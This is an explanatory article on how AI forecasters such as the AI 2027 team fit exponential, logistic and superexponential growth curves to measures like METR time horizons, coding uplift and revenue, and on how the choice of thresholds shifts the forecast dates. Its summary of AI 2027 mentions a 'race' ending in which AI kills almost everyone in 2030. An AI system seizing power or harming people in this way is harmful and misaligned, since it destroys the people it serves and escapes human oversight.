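# Growth curves in AI scenarios: how they are chosen, how they mislead and how to check them

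## What is a growth curve in an AI scenario, and how does it yield a date?

An AI scenario is a detailed story of one possible future of artificial intelligence. Many scenarios get their dates from a growth curve, which is a line drawn through past measurements of some quantity and continued into the future. The quantity is something researchers have measured for several years, such as the computing power used to train AI models or the length of the tasks those models can finish. The writer extends the line to a level that would mean some important event had happened, for instance that AI could do all of a company's programming, and places the event in the story at the date when the line reaches that level.

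### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent scenario, has its date in the title. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, in dated chapters that start in mid-2025 and go month by month through 2027. In 2027 OpenBrain's AI takes over programming, then research, and within about a year is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humanity survives.

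The five authors published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work with Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. They also published numerical supplements on computing power, the goals an AI might have, the speed of progress after coding is automated, and when that automation would happen. The last of these, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), contains the growth curves.

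### Scenario and forecast, median and mode

A forecast spreads probability over many outcomes, while a scenario follows one of them in detail. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable, so a writer can believe the outline and doubt nearly every detail. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the team tried to choose the most likely course for the big points, such as the timing and the government's involvement. The team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the exact goals that the AI develops in the story. The team also couldn't simply write down the most likely event for each month, because an upheaval with a 3% chance every month would then never occur in the story, although it has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once over three years.

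The median arrival date is the time by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and the modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. These definitions come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The two dates differ when a distribution is lopsided, as forecasts of AI milestones usually are, because the event cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive decades late. In April 2025, Lifland forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task the best company engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. His median was 2030 and his 80% interval ran from 2026 to some time after 2050, so it extended four years before the median and more than twenty after it. Probability in such a distribution is concentrated in the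 early years, so the modal year tends to fall before the median.

This is how a scenario set in 2027 could come from people who mostly expected later dates. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches top human experts across the board, was 2027 when the writing began and 2028 by publication, when Lifland's was 2031. The story kept its date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one that runs faster than about four in five of the futures the team could imagine. In November 2025 the team added a note to the front page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

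Their views have since moved in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later, to 2030. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 after all, if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

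### The measured series: time horizons

To get a date, a forecaster draws a curve through a measured series and extends it to a threshold that stands for the milestone. In the timelines supplement to *AI 2027*, the most important series is the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation group METR introduced in March 2025.

Researchers can express an AI's ability in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. The shortest tasks took a person 1 to 30 seconds; one was to identify which of four files was a shell script. Some of the hardest took eight hours, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.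 GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The 80% horizon, which requires more reliable success, was four to six times shorter than the 50% one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the usual misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an AI works unattended; models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, since anyone could split them up. That person is also a newcomer to the project, like a freelancer, working on a tidy, self-contained problem that a computer can mark. Familiarity with the project makes a large difference to how long a task takes. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code,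 outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

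### The curve: exponential, logistic, hyperbolic

An exponential curve doubles in a fixed time. If $H_0$ is the value at the start, $t$ the time elapsed and $T$ the doubling time, then

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}.$$

On ordinary graph paper this bends upward ever more steeply. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t}{T},$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $1/T$. A logarithmic scale does the same thing to the graph. Equal distances on it stand for equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two takes up as much room as the step from one hour to two, and steady doubling looks like a steady climb. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. In AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the scenario's authors happily concede that a straight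 line is where they like a forecast to start.

Equal steps on the graph need not be equal steps in difficulty, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR-style data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

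A logistic curve, or S-curve, has a ceiling $L$:

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}.$$

Here $t_0$ is the time when the curve is halfway to the ceiling, and $k$ sets how fast it rises. Long before $t_0$, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula is approximately $L e^{k(t-t_0)}$, an ordinary exponential. Growth slows down and levels off only later. Scores on a test with a maximum mark often follow this shape.

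A hyperbolic curve goes the other way:

$$H(t) = \frac{C}{t_s - t}.$$

$C$ is a constant and $t_s$ is a fixed date. $H$ doubles each time the time left until $t_s$ halves. If $t_s$ is eight years off, the first doubling takes four years, the next takes two and the one after that takes one. $H$ grows without limit as $t_s$ approaches, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The hyperbola is one of many superexponential curves, whose doubling time shrinks as they rise. Lifland and Jurkovic used a different one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

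### The threshold, and a worked example

The threshold is the value on the measured scale at which the writer assumes the milestone has arrived. A simple example is a horizon of one working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours. The other inputs, from Lifland and Jurkovic, are an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025.

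A month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 668 times the starting value. Nine doublings multiply the start by 512 and ten by 1,024, so the number needed lies between them: $\log_2 668 \approx 9.4$. At 4.5 months each, 9.4 doublings take about 42 months. Counting from March 2025, the curve crosses the threshold around September 2028. With $H^*$ for the threshold, the whole calculation fits on one line:

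$$t = T \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right).$$

In this formula, the date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the threshold or the starting value. The threshold and the starting value sit inside a logarithm, so an error of a factor of two in either moves the date by one doubling time, here 4.5 months. Starting from the 50% horizon, which is four to six times longer than the 80% one, brings the date forward by 9 to 12 months. The doubling time multiplies the number of doublings, so an error in it changes the whole wait proportionally. With the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the same 9.4 doublings take about 66 months and the date moves to late 2030.

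In practice, forecasters revise several inputs together. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed all three. It switched to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, and added newly tested models. It cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's version and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold from three-year tasks to one-year tasks because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, lowering the threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo's median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

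Time horizons are only one possible series. Lifland and Jurkovic also extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The November 2026 update used series including "labour uplift", the factor by which AI assistance speeds up employees' work, and "research taste", skill in choosing which experiments to run.

| Forecast | Series | Curve | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
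| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 50% time horizon | Exponential | One working month | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | Best RE-Bench score | Logistic, ceiling near 2.0 | Score of 1.5, about the level of the best human | 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Labour uplift, as employees report it | Exponential | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Research taste | Straight line | Superhuman AI researcher | By the end of 2027 |

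### Effective compute

The horizontal axis can show effective compute instead of time. AI models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because better algorithms and data get more out of each unit, and effective compute combines the two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the "compute efficiency gain". If a company trains a model with five times the computing power of its predecessor, using methods that need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises fifteenfold.

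Hardware growth is easier to estimate than software progress. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8 times a year. The later essay's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's later forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, uses this quantity. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the original version used time horizons to set how much effective compute an "automated coder" requires. With an automated coder, a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the required amount, so it depends on two curves, horizon against effective compute and effective compute against time. If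 companies buy fewer chips, the date becomes later even though the first curve has not changed.

### From one date to a range

Lifland and Jurkovic gave most inputs a range, such as 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time, and had a computer repeatedly draw values at random and record the date each draw produced. They added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies may have better models in-house than the public ones METR tests. In the time-horizon version, both forecasters' median date for the superhuman coder was 2027, with an 80% interval of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

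Those medians are earlier than the plain calculation's date of September 2028, even though both forecasters required a horizon longer than one month, because many of the simulated futures had shrinking doubling times and the simulation let AI speed up its own development. Lifland's median of 2030, quoted earlier, was a judgement that took in the simulation's result but also allowed for the chance that the model was wrong or had left something out.

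## How do scenario writers choose milestones and thresholds?

Past data can't settle which time horizon would mean the end of human programming at an AI company, because that has never happened. Older forecasts took their thresholds from comparisons with humans, while *AI 2027* tried to derive one from the programmer's job itself.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report in 2020, usually called "Bio Anchors", that forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used effective compute as the curve and set the threshold at the computation needed to train a model to match a human brain. The report's median forecast was 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

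Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so a person's brain performs roughly $10^{24}$ operations by the time they reach adult competence. This was Cotra's lowest anchor. The highest, about $10^{41}$, was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that produced us. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

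Those middle estimates depended heavily on Cotra's "effective horizon length", which AI Futures Project explains as how much experience a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Training takes relatively little compute if this is one second of experience. If it is an hour, the same amount of feedback requires 3,600 times as much experience. Despite the similar name, this is a different quantity from METR's time horizon.

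The 2050 median now looks late, mainly because the curve rose faster than expected. Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model used the same kind of brain-based threshold and originally gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than its inputs implied, and the model with newer figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project. The threshold itself may have been reasonable, though nobody can test it until the event happens. AI Futures Project's forecasters now think that AI's test results are better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

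### Aschenbrenner's school ages

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Its best-known graph plots effective compute against time on a logarithmic scale. Labels beside the curve compare GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. Effective compute grew roughly 100,000-fold, or five orders of magnitude, between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expected a similar increase by the end of 2027 and inferred a similar jump in ability, from a smart high-school student to an AI that could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer.

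The growth rates in this argument are estimates of real quantities, but the labels are impressions. No test measures whether a model is at the level of a "preschooler", so the graph can't establish that another five orders of magnitude would bring as large a gain in ability as the last five. The final label also differs in kind from the others, since it names a job rather than an age.

Some forecasters still expect something close to Aschenbrenner's date. In the August 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, which only has to take over the coding, was November 2027, though Lifland's own was January 2030. Aschenbrenner's school-age labels have held up less well, because they suit a learner whose abilities rise more or less together. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research forecast in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that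 by the end of 2026 AIs would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The 90% horizon would be more like hours or days, a combination that doesn't match a pupil of any age.

Effective compute also has problems as a measure of ability. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues stopped showing it by default on their website, partly because they increasingly doubted that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do. They replaced it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests.

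### The superhuman coder: six weeks or ten years?

Lifland told AXRP that when the team began writing, Kokotajlo felt AIs were already very good at most things except long projects with many steps. On that view, the natural thing to measure is how long a task an AI can finish.

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder (SC) by what a company could do with the AI using 5% of the company's computing power. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Coding tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run.

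A threshold at the human level is hard to set because people don't have a time horizon in the same sense as AIs. AI Futures Project points out that a poor programmer can't write short programs or long ones, while a good programmer can write both. People who get stuck on a hard task usually do better with more time, whereas an AI working beyond its horizon stops improving.

Lifland's median for the required 80% horizon was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, both in working time at 2,000 hours a year.

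METR chose a short threshold of one month, borrowing an argument from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He argued that an AI could write large applications and make scientific discoveries if it outperformed most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task. New employees also take about a month to become useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn its way around a company's code as they do. Jurkovic pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, so an AI with a horizon no longer than that might beat people at many coding tasks. AI Futures Project thinks the low figure mostly reflects people giving up, since few would spend months on an artificial task for limited pay.

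Lifland began with real work. If an AI could fairly consistently do projects that take the best engineers six months, he thought, it could probably automate large coding projects. He then converted six months of real work into METR's units and got 10 years. He had several reasons for making the figure longer:

- METR's tasks give clearer feedback than most real projects.
- The people METR timed were competent, but they were not the best engineers and not always experts in the task.
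- They were newcomers to the code, which inflates the horizon of any AI that completes the same task.

One consideration favored a lower threshold, because some of METR's scoring is harsher than a real employer would be. Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years. The upper end allows for the possibility that METR's tests are a very poor guide to the job, so that an AI might need an extremely high score on them to manage even a few months of real work.

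From a starting horizon of 15 minutes, Jurkovic's threshold is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16.3. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in December 2028 and Lifland's in April 2031. Lifland's own interval for the threshold spans almost 14 doublings, or more than five years at that pace. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the extra doublings to Lifland's threshold add less than eight months. This partly explains how both forecasters could get a median of 2027.

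### Listing what the test leaves out

A single horizon threshold has to account for every difference between benchmark tasks and real work. Lifland preferred a method that lists the missing abilities and estimates how long each will take. It starts when an AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks described earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic then defined a series of harder milestones, each adding a feature of real work, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace separated each from the next. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

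| What the AI must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests or feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

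These are median estimates in months. Added up, they come to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, before any allowance for AI speeding up its own development. (The median of a total isn't exactly the total of the medians, but the comparison is fair enough.)

FutureSearch expected month-long tasks sooner than the other two did. Its forecasters differed from them most over feedback. They could point to RE-Bench, where AI agents called the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that improves its work by constantly checking its score may do badly in a job that provides no score. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch stressed that the starting point is only an AI that can do controlled tasks of about 500 lines of code, each taking a skilled person around eight hours.

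The list makes disagreements like this visible, unlike a threshold of "10 years". But most of its entries are still guesses. Lifland and Jurkovic had trends for task length and for cost and speed, and they acknowledged that they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously.

### From superhuman coder to automated coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model and made the automated coder (AC) its main coding milestone. An AI counts as an AC if a present-day AI company with no human programmers, using 5% of its computing power to run the AI, could code as fast as it would with its human programmers and no AI. Unlike the superhuman coder (SC), an AC doesn't have to work 30 times as fast or run in 30 times the numbers. The original forecast had allowed a median of four months for meeting the SC's requirements on cost and speed, so the forecast date for an AC can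 be earlier than for an SC even if the forecasters expect the same pace of progress as before.

The bar for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has become easier to reach. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined an SAR as an AI that could do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. In the newer model, an SAR has to match the productivity of a project whose researchers are all as good as its best one, but it need not be 30 times faster or more numerous. It must also qualify as an automated coder and match top human researchers in research taste, which the model measures by the value a researcher gets from each chosen experiment. By August 2026, Lifland's median estimate was that top researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher does.

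The horizon threshold for the AC stayed contentious. Kokotajlo at first set it at three years, while Lifland's median was more than a century.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his threshold to one year after trying Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. There is a reasonable argument for this. A threshold is an estimate of how useful an AI with a given score will be, so a forecaster who finds a model more useful than expected from its score should revise the estimate. But Kokotajlo and colleagues gave no measure of how impressive the model was, and they had also counted its test results among their reasons for adopting a faster doubling time. Evidence from one model therefore brought the date forward twice, through the curve and through the threshold. Both changes could be right, but the change to the threshold is much harder for others to check.

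In January 2026, METR also changed the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons. For Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others, which took the total from 170 to 228. A one-year horizon on the new set therefore isn't quite the same achievement as one on the old set.

### Could any finite horizon be enough?

In December 2025, Kokotajlo was asking whether the automated coder milestone required a horizon of one month or one of 100 years. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were no longer sure that any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone.

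The doubt arises because "horizon" is ambiguous. Kokotajlo prefers a definition, set out by AI Futures Project, that compares AI with people. An AI has a one-year horizon if you should use it for tasks much shorter than a year and hire a person for tasks much longer. Under this definition, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so a plain exponential curve will never reach the threshold.

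METR's definition instead uses the AI's own success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that people also fail more often as tasks get longer. An AI could do better than people at every task length and still succeed less than half the time on very long tasks, which would give it a finite horizon. So there may be a finite threshold on METR's scale, but comparing AI with people doesn't show where it is.

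### Coding uplift

Kokotajlo had wanted since at least December 2025 to extrapolate coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, and the team added it to the model in August 2026. Uplift is more closely tied to the arrival of an automated coder than a test score is, because an automated coder is by definition an AI that can do those engineers' work.

Other measures of AI's part in programming are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues against using the share of code that AI writes. In late 2025 AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic kept, yet employees reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. A company can generate a lot of low-value code without getting much more done.

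The simple version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the gain. If the gain doubles every $T$ months, the time from today's uplift $U_0$ to the threshold $U^*$ is

$$t = T \cdot \log_2\!\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$ doublings, or about 21 months, so the threshold is reached in May 2028.

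Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a much earlier date. In April 2026 employees put their uplift at 4 on average. Lifland and colleagues derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the surveys, after correcting for an unusually strong new model. The gain then has to rise only from 3 to 19, which takes 2.7 doublings, or about nine months, so the date moves to May 2027.

The choice of threshold has little effect on the forecast date. The full AI Futures Model sets the threshold at 32, but the authors used 20 because they thought the model ignored some of the less efficient ways to use AI for coding. Using 32 instead makes Kokotajlo's date only three and a half months later.

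The forecast date is much more sensitive to the estimate of present uplift, because when the gain is close to zero, a small measurement error is proportionally large. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. With that starting value and a five-month doubling time, the threshold is about 44 months away, in spring 2030.

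The surveys have the opposite weakness, since an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is correct but the starting value is too high. The uplift method therefore shifts much of the uncertainty from a threshold that nobody can observe yet to today's uplift, which better studies could measure.

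Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, also prefers uplift. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa called time horizons too poorly defined to support a precise forecast and linked uplift to the fraction $f$ of tasks that AI can do:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

The formula assumes that AI does its share so quickly that only the human share takes time. If AI does half the tasks, people finish twice as fast. A 20-fold uplift corresponds to AI doing 95% of the tasks, and a 100-fold uplift to 99%. Whether a model can give a date for full automation depends on where its automation curve levels off. In Kwa's model the fraction approaches 100% but never reaches it, so Kwa forecast the date of 99% automation. The AI Futures Model's curve levels off at 105% by default, which guarantees that an AI can eventually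 do all the coding. Kwa found that number somewhat arbitrary.

### Company revenue

The other method added in August 2026 uses revenue, on the reasoning that customers will pay more for AI as it becomes able to do more of their work. Companies also measure revenue more carefully than anyone has measured uplift.

An earlier version simply extrapolated revenue. In December 2025 AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1 times annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. AI Futures Project admitted that there was something silly about this extrapolation, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

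The August version predicts revenue from ability instead of extending a revenue trend through time. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the forecasters extended that relationship to estimate revenue when an automated coder arrives. The model can therefore account for changes such as a slowdown in data centre construction, which would slow the growth of ability and so of revenue. Revenue can still rise for reasons other than ability, such as a company devoting more of its chips to serving customers or earning a larger margin.

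The revenue threshold is again a guess, and the definition of an automated coder doesn't imply a particular figure. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by about 15 months. They gave uplift the most weight of the three methods. All three produced similar dates, but the forecasters had chosen the inputs by judgement.

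### What makes a threshold good?

A good threshold is one that people can observe. The automated coder is hard to observe because it is defined by a choice between programmers and AI that no company is likely to face. A company's own staff might know which it would choose long before anyone else does.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research made this vague milestone easier to judge by translating it into work that AI would be able to take over: essentially all AI research and development, nearly all the remote scientific work at a given company in most fields, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction would be false if AIs were obviously incapable of this work at the start of July 2027.

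Fixing the threshold in advance also lets scenario writers set checkpoints. Redwood Research worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and estimated that, for Anthropic to be on course, AI would have to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. It published these figures in late 2025, before anyone could adjust them to fit the results. People could still dispute whether a checkpoint had been met, because Redwood Research hadn't said whose measurement would count. Anthropic's April survey gave an average of 4, above the June checkpoint, while METR's result of 1.04 to 1.2 was far below even the March one.

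The hardest requirement to meet is evidence that the event will happen when the threshold is reached. A forecaster could look for such evidence by measuring the same models in several ways and checking whether those with longer horizons reliably provide greater uplift at work. Kwa suggested repeating uplift studies over time, analysing records of people using coding agents, and listing the jobs that AI takes over each year. Little historical data exists for testing the relationship, because AI automated hardly any of its own development before 2025.

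## How much does the date depend on the shape of the curve?

Each run of Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation used one of three curves for the time horizon, chosen at random: an exponential, the superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or a subexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% more. Lifland gave the exponential a 45% probability, the superexponential 45% and the subexponential 10%. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

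AI Futures Project reports that, with every other input at Lifland's median, the superhuman coder arrived in September 2028 on the exponential curve and in January 2027 on the superexponential one. So the year in the scenario's title depends a good deal on the superexponential curve, which neither forecaster gave more than a 50% chance.

### From a rule to a formula

Lifland and Jurkovic described the superexponential curve in words and gave no equation for it. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal went through the forecast's code in June 2025 and showed in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the curve's consequences are easier to see in a formula.

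Let $T_0$ be the first doubling time and $a$ the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The forecasters used $T_0 = 4.5$ months and $a = 0.1$, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for $n$ doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

$$t = T_0\left[1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots + (1-a)^{n-1}\right] = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-a)^n}{a}.$$

Rearranging this gives the number of doublings completed by time $t$:

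$$(1-a)^n = 1 - \frac{at}{T_0}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln\left(1 - at/T_0\right)}{\ln(1-a)}.$$

The horizon after $n$ doublings is $H_0 \cdot 2^n$. Putting the expression for $n$ into this gives the curve:

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{at}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-a)}.$$

The exponent is negative, because $\ln(1-a)$ is. With the forecasters' numbers it is about $-6.58$, and the formula becomes

$$H(t) = 15 \text{ minutes} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58},$$

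with $t$ in months. The bracket starts at 1 and shrinks steadily towards 0. A negative power of a number close to zero is enormous, so the horizon shoots up as $t$ approaches 45 months, and at 45 months it is infinite. Counting from March 2025, that is December 2028.

In general the singularity comes at $t = T_0/a$, which doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold. Beyond the singularity the formula stops making sense. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. They accepted that this did not automatically rule out the curve, because the simulation stops once the horizon reaches the threshold and the formula might be a fair approximation until then. But they thought such an odd curve needed strong evidence.

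The curve belongs to the same family as the hyperbola described earlier. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, $a$ is 0.5, the exponent is $-1$ and the formula is a hyperbola. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the curve is gentler but still ends in a singularity.

### Why the threshold nearly stops mattering

The table shows how many months after March 2025 each curve reaches a given 80% horizon. All three curves start at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and the figures leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research. The last row is the top of Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold.

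| Horizon required (working time) | Doublings | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 9.4 | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| One year | 13.0 | 34 | 58 | 110 |
| Ten years | 16.3 | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 41 | 104 | 365 |

Raising the threshold from one month to ten years delays the date by 31 months on the exponential curve and by more than eight years on the subexponential one. On the superexponential curve the delay is less than nine months.

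The doublings left after the first $n$ take a total of $T_0(1-a)^n/a$, even though there are infinitely many of them. When the horizon reaches one working month, all the remaining doublings fit into the next 17 months. When it reaches ten years, they fit into about eight months. So if the curve is right, getting the threshold wrong by a factor of a thousand changes the estimated date only slightly.

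Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, put this point to Lifland, who broadly agreed but said it depended on how strongly superexponential the curve was. The value of $a$ measures that strength. With everything else unchanged, the curve reaches the ten-year threshold in 51 months if $a$ is 5%, 42 months if it is 8%, 37 at the forecasters' 10%, and 28 at 15% (the figure on the team's best-known graph, which did not come from this model). If $a$ is 1%, the curve is still superexponential by definition, but it takes 68 months, almost as long as the exponential.

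The time until the singularity is still proportional to the doubling time $T_0$, which multiplies the whole expression. With $a$ at 10%, the forecasters' range of 2.5 to 9 months for $T_0$ puts the singularity anywhere from April 2027 to September 2032.

A superexponential curve therefore makes disagreement over thresholds matter much less, but it adds a new input, $a$, that is just as hard to estimate. Researchers can at least argue about what a month-long or a ten-year task involves, but nobody had measured $a$. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues had set it at 0.9 because that seemed roughly reasonable.

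### A start of 15 nanoseconds

The original simulation used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. It also started every run with a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR had published error bars for that figure. titotal objected to both choices, but was more troubled by the fixed 10%.

Lifland replied that a range for the starting horizon would make little difference, and the formula confirms this. Starting from 30 minutes instead of 15 brings the ten-year date forward by 4.5 months on the exponential curve and by less than a month on the superexponential. When he later gave $a$ a range as well, the median moved by only about a month. A range centred on 10% leaves the middle of the forecast roughly where it was, but it doesn't show whether 10% is the right centre.

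titotal reported a more revealing test by a Reddit user, mambo-12345, who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and ran the simulation again. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

This result is absurd, since an AI that can only manage 15 nanoseconds of human work can't do anything. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which add more than 13 years on the exponential curve. On the superexponential curve, they delay the ten-year threshold by about eight months, because the limit in the formula stays at 45 months.

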